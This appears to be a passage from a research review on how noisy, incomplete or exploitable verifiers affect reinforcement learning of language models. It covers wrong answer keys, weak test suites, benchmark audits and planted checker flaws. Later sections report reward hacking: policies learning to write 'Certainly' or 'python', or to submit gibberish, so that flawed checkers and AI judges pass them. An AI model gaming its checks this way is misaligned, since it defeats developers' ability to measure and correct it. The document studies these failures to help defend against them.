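Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. In the paper's September 2026 revision, the clean runs averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. The runs with 5% to 20% noise stayed within 1 point of this average. Those with 25% noise were 1.4 points below it, and those with 30% were 2.0 points below.

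The intervals around these averages are wide. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it reflects variation between runs on the same 90 validation problems. A different set of problems would add more uncertainty. Damage is obvious from 40% noise, where the best reward was 8.3 points below the clean baseline. At 50% it was 30.1 points below. (Even then the model improved on its untrained score, from 0.487 to about 0.60, probably because the flips left the penalty for missing code in place.)

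A real checker would rarely reverse every verdict in a group. It might fail to parse the notation in one problem's answer and reject all the right attempts, but it wouldn't usually accept all the wrong ones too. In another set of runs, Plesner and colleagues chose separately whether to reject all the right attempts and whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happens, every attempt in the group gets the same score and the group produces no update.

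With a 50% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second, training loses half of its groups and reverses only 2.5% of them. The best reward in that run was 0.896, close to the clean average of 0.900. This was only one run, but it fits the idea that losing groups mostly wastes computing, while false contrasts within groups mislead the policy. Plesner and colleagues also trained with two AI judges, and the weaker judge did far more damage than moderate rates of random flips.

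### Whether more computing makes up for noise

If random errors only slow learning, a developer could compensate for a bad checker by training more. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They varied the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates from 0% to 50% and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem.

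More rollouts helped at every noise level, but models trained with noisy verdicts still scored lower than those trained without noise. For the larger model, a curve fitted to the results gives a gain of about 3.4 points of accuracy each time the number of rollouts doubles. The same curve gives a loss of about 18 points when both error rates are 40%. Going from 8 rollouts to 32 would recover about 7 of those points.

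The fitted curve can't show whether the gap closes, because it assumes that extra rollouts help equally at every noise level. It also predicts that a checker with 27% false negatives and no false positives would beat a perfect checker by about 8 points, although Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives always hurt. The most likely explanation is that accuracy stays nearly flat at low noise and then drops sharply, which a simple curve can't fit. Each setting also had only one run.

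A smaller experiment, with both kinds of error at equal rates, used between 4 and 64 rollouts. The larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 rollouts than with no errors and 4 rollouts. More rollouts can therefore make up for noise, but here that took up to 16 times as many, and 64 rollouts with an error-free checker would usually work better still.

This doesn't refute the theory, because Rad and colleagues predict that noisy training catches up after enough updates, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues went through the problems once and varied the number of attempts per problem. They also used a KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues expect to make the gap permanent. A longer run in the same setup might not have helped, though, since the training reward leveled off well before the end of the run.

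Plesner and colleagues, who used no KL penalty, found much smaller losses at moderate noise. They also used larger models and different problems, and they reversed whole groups of verdicts instead of single ones. Any of these differences could explain part of the disagreement.

### Wrong answer keys

The random flips in these experiments don't recur every time the policy sees the same problem. Suppose training visits each task five times, and each visit has a 10% chance of reversing the verdicts. Fewer than 1% of tasks will then have wrong verdicts on most of their visits. If instead 10% of the answer keys are wrong, 10% of tasks will have wrong verdicts on all five visits.

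The effect of a wrong key depends on which answer it contains. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues that a label affects training only if the policy can produce attempts that match it. If the correct answer is 15 but the key lists 8,412, the policy may never produce 8,412. The checker then rejects every attempt, and the policy is not updated.

An error in the key is worse if the policy often makes the same mistake. Suppose the right answer is 15 but the key has 12, and of ten attempts, four answer 15, three answer 12 and three answer something else. The three attempts that match the key each get an advantage of +1.53, and the four correct ones each get −0.65. On this problem the false-negative rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is 50%, so J is −0.5 and training pushes the policy away from the right answer.

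Error rates averaged over the dataset hide wrong answer keys. If one problem in ten has a key that rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the incorrect ones, and the rest have perfect checkers, the average false-negative rate is 10%, the average false-positive rate is 5%, and J (one minus the sum of the two rates) is 0.85. The checker looks good on average, but the policy still learns the wrong answer to a tenth of the problems and may carry the faulty method over to others.

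Zhu and Kang measured the effect of such keys on mathematics problems. They started with a dataset from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues. The dataset's keys were supposedly wrong answers that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger model, listed all the valid answers to each problem. A rule-based checker and then a GPT-5 judge compared the keys with these lists.

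The procedure identified 16.4% of the keys as right and removed them, leaving 12,769 problems. The actual share of right keys may have been higher. Zhu and Kang found 8 right keys in their initial sample of 20, which would have had only about a 1% chance of happening if the true share were 16.4%. But they found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100.

They then trained the same model on these wrong keys. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, another US competition. Smaller amounts of noise lowered scores less, but no amount was harmless. The average loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%.

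The average training reward was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones. This makes sense, since the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. Training on them made the model more confident in its own mistakes. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Keys that were random numbers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. Most random keys should match no attempt and so produce no update. But when a key does match an attempt, that attempt is almost always wrong, and a single attempt marked correct out of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. The dataset had no correct keys to offset these updates.

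Zhu and Kang also studied real mistakes by human annotators. In BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, the checker runs the model's query and the query in the answer key and compares the results. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples by hand and corrected 372, with one author proposing each correction and another checking it. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Another group had separately corrected the test set, so errors in the test questions probably don't explain the difference.

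Changing the training method didn't make up for wrong answer keys. With half of the mathematics keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to basic GRPO, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. The forward correction fell short even when given the true error rate, because an average rate doesn't identify which keys are wrong. It treats problems with correct and wrong keys the same way, so it can't reverse the updates that the wrong keys cause.

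### Which claims of robustness survive

Shao and colleagues reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on entirely wrong answers brought its score within 5 points of what it reached when trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang found that many of those answers were in fact correct, which undermines the claim. After they removed the correct answers, the gap on MATH-500 grew to 9 points, and training on the remaining answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

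Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The mislabeled data can't explain this gain, because random rewards don't use answer keys. The gain also seems to contradict the theory, which predicts no improvement when J is 0.

Shao and colleagues' explanation, quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, is that the model had already learned during pretraining to write code to help it reason about mathematics, and training made it do so more often. Models from other families improved little or got worse.

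The model may also have seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but the 21.4-point gain is poor evidence that a model can learn new mathematics from random verdicts.

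In the other well-known result, from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards in mathematics training. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers are usually deterministic, so their errors don't resemble random flips. This objection limits how far the result applies but doesn't refute it. When both error rates are 40%, J is still 0.2, so Rad and colleagues would also expect the model to learn.

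However, the 3 points lost to random flips are a large share of what accurate verdicts added. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "first, I need to," without checking its answers, and it reached over 70%. This suggests that accurate verdicts added at most about 5 points.

The result also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to pretraining. In that paper, a Llama model behaved more like Qwen in reinforcement learning after further pretraining on mathematics.

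## Coverage: how much of the goal the checker tests

A checker can be consistent and still fail to test most of what the developer wanted. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and the checker tests only whether the output is in order. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

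The test checks only whether the output is in order, and an empty list is, so it passes. Running the test again gives the same result, so averaging over many runs doesn't help. The test also needs to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

The table adds one test at a time for the input [3, 1, 3, 2].

| Test added | Wrong output it excludes | Wrong output that still passes |
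|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | [3, 1, 3, 2] | [ ] |
| The output is as long as the input | [ ] | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in the output is also in the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| Each number appears as often as in the input | [1, 1, 1, 1] | none |

Only the output [1, 2, 3, 3] passes all four tests, but a function that returns [1, 2, 3, 3] for every input would pass them too. Testing a thousand random lists would rule out that function. It would not rule out a function that crashes on an empty input or takes an hour to sort a million numbers, unless the test lists include those cases.

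Software engineers often use "coverage" for the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The order test runs every line of a simple sorting function, so in that sense its coverage is 100%. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a method for strengthening the tests of bug fixes, distinguishes code that the tests never run from wrong behavior that the tests trigger but don't detect.

Coverage is hard to state as a percentage because nobody has a complete list of the goal's requirements. Researchers usually measure the effects of incomplete coverage instead, such as the share of accepted attempts that a stricter check rejects. This share depends on the policy that produced the attempts as well as on the tests.

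### The goal, the instruction and the test

Requirements can get lost between the goal and the instruction, or between the instruction and the test. Suppose someone wants a list of customers for a printed directory and writes "sort this list." Many programming languages put capital letters before lowercase ones by default, so "Zoe" comes before "adam." A program that sorts this way follows the instruction and can pass all four tests, but the directory is in the wrong order. Tests based only on the instruction wouldn't catch this. With the empty list, the requirement was lost between the instruction and the test, since anyone who read the instruction would expect the customers to still be on the list.

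A test can also be stricter than the instruction. If it requires customers with the same name to stay in their original order, it will reject some programs that follow the instruction fully.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team measures both gaps in software tasks. Instruction clarity is whether the instruction expresses the intended task well enough, and instruction–test alignment is whether the tests check what the instruction requires. An AI judge explores each task's code repository, runs commands, reads the tests and labels the task on both measures. The team compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators to calculate its precision (the share of its positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of good tasks that it recognized).

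| Judge, with three votes per task | Clarity: precision / recall | Alignment: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| Qwen-Max with examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max with examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Alignment is harder to judge because it requires inferring from the source code which behavior the tests check. Even with the reference fix, about a quarter of the tasks the judge labeled aligned were not. The clarity scores are high, but they don't measure the whole gap between goal and instruction. The judge has no access to what the user had in mind, so it can detect a vague instruction but not a clear one, such as "sort this list," that differs from what the user wanted.

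The team then filtered its training tasks with the judge. An internal Qwen model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen team also found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to be low quality.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks based on real bug reports, by having AI models compare each condition in a task's tests with its bug report. A condition counted as faulty only if a coding agent could write a reasonable fix that the tests rejected. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one faulty condition.

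They repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instruction and removed the others. On one task, one added sentence raised the starting model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs of each. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on held-out SWE-bench Verified problems and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. On both benchmarks, scores from individual runs overlapped between the two groups. Only 42 of the audited tasks had repaired instructions, so the result is mainly evidence for replacing bad tasks with good ones.

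A filter that took less work to apply dropped the tasks the starting model never solved, but it gave no gain on average. Those tasks rarely produced an update anyway. Tasks with unfair tests can do more harm when some attempts still pass. In one such task, the bug report called for a warning without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, and four others failed only that test. The update therefore made the two passing attempts more likely and the other six less likely, including the four that had done what the report called for.

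### What the usual validity check misses

Before training on a task, developers commonly check that its verifier rejects the starting state and accepts a reference solution. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on an agent that operates computers, writes this as

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

where R is the verifier's score, E₀ is the state of the computer at the start, and E* is its state after the reference solution. The check catches verifiers that always pass, always fail or can't run. (The checks that Reflection repeats five times to catch inconsistent scoring are of the same kind.)

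The order test meets both conditions because it rejects the unsorted list [3, 1, 3, 2] and accepts [1, 2, 3, 3]. But the check covers only these two outputs, so it doesn't show whether the test accepts [ ] or [1, 1, 1, 1]. The check also can't detect tests that are too strict, because the reference solution always has the incidental features those tests require.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a real software task. The task was to build a new cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests covered only error handling. They all pass even if the cache's write function does nothing and its read function always reports that it found nothing.

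Tencent's team notes that a reference solution and a verifier can have the same blind spot, so it adds two kinds of test case. It alters a successful result to make a plausible wrong one, which the verifier should reject. It also creates a different valid result, which the verifier should accept. For the sorting task, deleting a number from the correct output gives [1, 2, 3]. The order test accepts this, which reveals the missing requirement. For the directory, swapping two customers with the same name gives another valid result, so a test that rejects it is too strict.

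*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies this idea to automatically written test suites. It runs each suite on pools of right and wrong fixes for the same bug, instead of the usual single reference fix. This estimates both error rates, but only for the kinds of mistakes in the pools. Tencent's team therefore also looks for problems that appear when its agent attempts the tasks, and repairs the affected tasks.

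### Training on loose tests and on strict ones

Gaps in the tests don't always measurably harm the model. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared training on two sets of tests for MBPP, the Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. The original set has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated ones.

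Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, with GRPO on 250 problems for 400 steps. The model earned a reward for passing the original tests in five runs and for passing the MBPP+ tests in five others, with everything else the same. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the standard for judging it. A loss of less than 1.5 points from training on the original tests would count as acceptably small.

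On 292 held-out problems, the models trained on the MBPP+ tests scored 0.20 points higher. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points lower to 0.74 points higher, so the result met the standard. Zhang scored the held-out problems with the extended tests, which if anything should have favored the models trained on them.

The original tests had nevertheless rewarded many wrong programs. About 15% of the attempts they rewarded failed the MBPP+ tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 such cases recorded for this model and verified that 47.57% were wrong. (The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster in a few problems.) Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as MBPP+ tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the problem didn't allow, so failing a stricter test suite doesn't prove that a program is wrong. The share verified as wrong had been 68.84% under the first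 version of the audit's rules and fell as Zhang identified more of these other causes.

These numbers help explain why the harm was small. If 15% of rewarded attempts were suspect and about 48% of those were wrong, only about 7% of rewarded attempts were verified to be wrong. When both right and wrong programs in a group passed, they got the same advantage, so the update didn't favor the wrong ones. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted attempt, every accepted attempt failed the stricter tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to suspect programs.

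The share of suspect attempts also didn't grow during training. On most of the problems where the gap persisted, untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so Zhang concludes that training with the loose tests selected existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones. A bug in one small problem may also have little effect on others. The wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments did far more damage, but they rejected right answers as well as accepting wrong ones. The original MBPP tests mostly still rewarded correct programs.

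Loose tests could still be harmful despite this result. Training improved the held-out scores by only about 2 points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points, the upper bound of Zhang's main test, would be over a third of the benefit. The models were also small and the programs short. Two other small models gave similar results for the false positives, including in runs of 800 steps, but larger models may find gaps that these didn't.

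The MBPP+ tests also replaced the original tests and mostly didn't overlap with them, so the comparison isn't quite between fewer tests and more tests. Of the attempts that the MBPP+ tests rewarded, 1.4% failed an original test.

A cheap audit before training predicted where the original tests would reward suspect programs. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated

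leakiness = (programs that pass the original tests but fail MBPP+) / (programs that pass the original tests)

If 8 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 2 of those fail MBPP+, the leakiness is 25%. Problems with higher leakiness tended to have a larger share of suspect attempts during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On problems with some leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were suspect, compared with 2.1% on problems with none.

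For 250 problems, the audit takes 4,000 attempts and no training. It is less reliable on hard problems, where an estimate may be based on only one or two passing programs. It also needs a stricter set of tests, which most training tasks don't have. Even so, repairing the tests of the 18 worst problems would have removed about half of the suspect rewards.

The SWE-Gym study also found no clear benefit from stricter tests, this time with a larger model and real repositories. About 26% of the distinct fixes that passed the audited tasks' tests broke something else in the program. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 of the 512 audited tasks, and the new tests caught about a quarter of such fixes in a sample from training. The trained model's score changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both well within the variation between runs.

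Those benchmarks use ordinary tests that also accept some wrong fixes, so they couldn't show whether the model had become more careful. Zhang and colleagues also cite Arctic-SWE, a study that reported a gain from stronger tests. It used 4,889 tasks whose tests were known to be too loose, but ran each setting only once. In the SWE-Gym experiments, replacing tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes helped more than adding tests to catch wrong ones, though the added tests covered only part of the problem.

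### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Some benchmark tests require things the task description never asks for. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that human experts had already screened for unfair tests. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for.

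OpenAI chose problems for the audit that its model o3 often failed, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower in the full benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

The successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. For the revised version, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, although many needed changes only to the software that runs the tests. In 141 of the 480, the main problem was a test that required something missing from the instruction. In 34, the main problem was insufficient tests, for instance ones that left part of the change unchecked.

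Audits may undercount missing tests because a missing test can let a flawed attempt pass, leaving no failure to investigate, unlike a test that rejects good work. In OpenAI's audit, human engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review led by AI agents named it in 4.1%.

Tests for security problems can miss incomplete repairs too. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, experts found 8 incomplete fixes among 100 that passed the tests. The true number may be higher, because an expert reviewed a fix only when two AI ratings of it differed by more than 20 points out of 100.

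The gap is wider when the standard is whether a project would accept the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

That estimate allows for inconsistency among the reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points lower than the test scores.

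Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these failures. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of these problems. The newest model in the study is from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be quite different.

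A test that only looks at what a program does can't check some requirements. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a benchmark by the AI company Cognition. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. One model used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. To pass, a solution had to use the function correctly, a condition set by the project's maintainer.

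FrontierCode checks such requirements with an AI reviewer and uses ordinary programs where it can. One program limits which files a fix may change. Another runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code doesn't detect the bug. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns reviewers' extra requirements into separate tests. Each task includes a fix that solves the reported problem but violates the reviewer's requirement, and another that satisfies both. Together, the fixes show that the separate tests catch something the ordinary tests miss and that the requirement can be met.

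A maintainer's decision to merge a change is also an imperfect check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 proposed code changes by Tsay and colleagues, who found that a contributor's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers mattered more for acceptance than including tests. Training on merge decisions could therefore reward some things that have little to do with the code. It would also face the disagreements over taste described earlier.

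### Formal proofs and what they prove

When the instruction is itself a formal statement, a proof checker can test all of it. A checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, so an accepted proof shows that the statement holds in every case it covers. For example, the statement could be that for every list of numbers x, the output f(x) is in order and contains each number as often as x does. A proof would cover infinitely many lists, including those a test suite would leave out.

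However, the statement may not express what its author meant. If it requires only that f(x) is in order for every x, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the checker is right to accept the very short proof. Even the complete statement can miss the goal, because it doesn't specify how long sorting may take or whether "Zoe" should come before "adam."

Mathematical statements can go wrong less visibly. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 instead of −2. Someone who translates a theorem into Lean without noticing this may prove a different claim. A statement can also rest on a condition that nothing satisfies. For example, it's possible to prove that every list shorter than itself is sorted, because no such list exists.

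A developer can test a formal statement much as Tencent's team tests its verifiers. If the empty-list function satisfies the statement, a requirement is missing. If a trusted sorting function doesn't satisfy it, the statement is too strict or wrong. These tests find only the mistakes that someone thought to look for, so a person still has to read the statement and compare it with the goal. That is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a statement of a few lines can have a proof many pages long.

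## Resistance to exploitation: what happens when the model learns the checker's errors

A gap in a checker does limited damage if the policy doesn't exploit it more often as training proceeds. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, for instance, the share of suspect programs stayed level throughout training. But the false-positive rate of the editable checker described earlier rose because changing the file worked every time. The same can happen with any feature that a checker wrongly rewards and the policy can produce at will.

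Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also every answer that contains a certain word. The policy solves the task with probability s and writes the word with probability f, independently of whether it solves the task. The checker rejects an attempt only if it is wrong and lacks the word, so the average reward is

R = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − f)

A small increase in s raises the reward by (1 − f) times that increase, and a small increase in f raises it by (1 − s) times that increase.

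Suppose the policy starts by solving the task in 20% of attempts (s) and writing the word that fools the checker in 5% (f). The false-positive rate is then 5% and Youden's index is 0.95, which looks excellent. The reward rises at a rate of 0.95 with s and 0.80 with f, but writing a word is far easier to learn than solving more tasks. By the time the word is in 90% of attempts, the false-positive rate is 90% and the reward rises at a rate of only 0.10 with s. Once the word is in every attempt, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

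The gain from writing the word is 1 − s, so the incentive to write it should be strongest on hard tasks, which the policy rarely solves. But the formula doesn't account for whether attempts with the word are as good as attempts without it, which matters a great deal.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of known kinds in an otherwise perfect checker. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer, so they could track the model's true accuracy and both of the checker's error rates at every step. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each.

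The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on 500 further problems.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
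| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The policy improved more slowly but ended up close to where a perfect checker would have taken it. (OLMo with half of its right answers rejected is a doubtful case, since it was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.)

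Systematic false negatives do little harm when the policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write text that the language-detection software misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policy couldn't adapt this way if the checker rejected every answer in some subject, because there would be no accepted answers to reinforce.

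Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted answers within 10% of the right one, its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt got full reward and accuracy leveled off well below the clean result, a pattern Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, while rewarding "python" led to collapse, with both models ending far below their untrained accuracy.

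These patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the arithmetic is simple, and most of the runs had only one planted error, while real checkers can have several that interact. When the researchers combined the ban on English with the reward for "Certainly," OLMo collapsed, but Qwen was only delayed because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing the word.

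### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

When the rewarded word was "Certainly," the policy opened with it and then did the arithmetic much as before. When the word was "python," the policy wrote something resembling a program and then gave an arbitrary number as the program's output. In that case, training had reinforced, along with the word, a whole way of answering that didn't produce correct sums.

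Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a feature t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the attempts y in S_t

S_t is the set of attempts that have the feature, and A* is the advantage each attempt would get from a perfect checker. If two of eight attempts in a group are right, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If a phrase appears in three attempts, including both right ones, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96. If it appears only in wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

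To test the idea, they picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of 9,216 answers by the untrained OLMo model. They then trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
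| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers. Accuracy then leveled off because the checker passed every answer. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start and disappeared otherwise. "Let me verify" did no damage because training on correct answers made it rarer before the policy came to depend on it.

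Conditional advantage predicts the direction of the damage better than its size. The phrase "Reason step by" was only slightly associated with wrong answers at the start, but the words come from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering. Training produced a far worse version of the behavior than the one in the original sample. The measure is also hard to use as a warning, because calculating it requires a perfect checker and a list of the features that trigger errors, and a developer who had that list would fix the errors.

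The effect also depends on whether the policy ever produces the feature. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through other training, never wrote "python" on these problems, so a checker with that flaw trained it as well as a perfect one. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the base models stopped exploiting it. Writing "python" then yields an average reward of 0.5 per attempt, while doing the arithmetic eventually yields around 0.9. When "python" was rewarded 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about step 100, which is consistent with this explanation.

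The experiment with one-sided tolerance is the clearest evidence against judging a checker by its initial error rate. The one-sided checker allowed errors only above the right answer, or only below it, which halved the range of accepted wrong answers. It wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start than the two-sided checker but did more harm, especially to OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers scatter by a few points. A checker that accepts 90 to 110 rewards the policy most for aiming at 100, but one that accepts only 100 to 110 rewards it most for aiming at about 105, so training with the second checker teaches the policy to overestimate. After training, both checkers have false-positive rates near 100%, but only the one-sided checker has pushed the policy away from the right answer.

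### A better judge that trained a worse model

Experiments with planted errors don't show whether a policy would find the flaws in a checker built for real use. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested this in mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025, later retitled *From Accuracy to Robustness*). When checkers that compared answers using fixed rules accepted an answer, they were right over 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. So Huang and colleagues added a small language model as a judge to recheck every answer the rules rejected.

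They then trained the judge to grade more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. By these measures, the trained judge should have given the better reward.

For a while, the trained judge did about as well as the original. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.1% on six benchmarks when it learned from the rules alone, 58.3% with the original judge and 58.1% with the trained judge. But around iteration 450, the reward from the trained judge rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, which served as the ground-truth check, did not. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. Its benchmark accuracy then fell and the run collapsed. Training with the original judge stayed stable.

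Huang and colleagues also tested each judge on 13 kinds of bogus answer. The trained judge accepted answers with one kind of misleading opening 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% before its training. But it accepted gibberish only 10.6% of the time, down from 20.8%, even though gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used. Testing known tricks therefore didn't reliably predict what would happen in the policy's training either. One likely reason is that such a test averages over many strings, while a policy needs only one that works.

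Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. On the six kinds of trick the paper reports in detail, two such judges were fooled at most 1.1% of the time. Gupta and Joshi add that a judge of this type held up when used in training.

### Judging the steps or the criteria

Scoring each step of a solution gives the policy more information than scoring only the result, but also more to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024. The only reward came from process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a mathematical argument.

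With a judge from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. To find out what the judge was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. So 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, came from wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for most of it to have come from better mathematics.

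Rewording seemed harmless before the training, because it changed a larger Skywork judge's scores on ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. The bias toward certain wording showed up clearly only in text written by a policy trained to get high scores from the judge.

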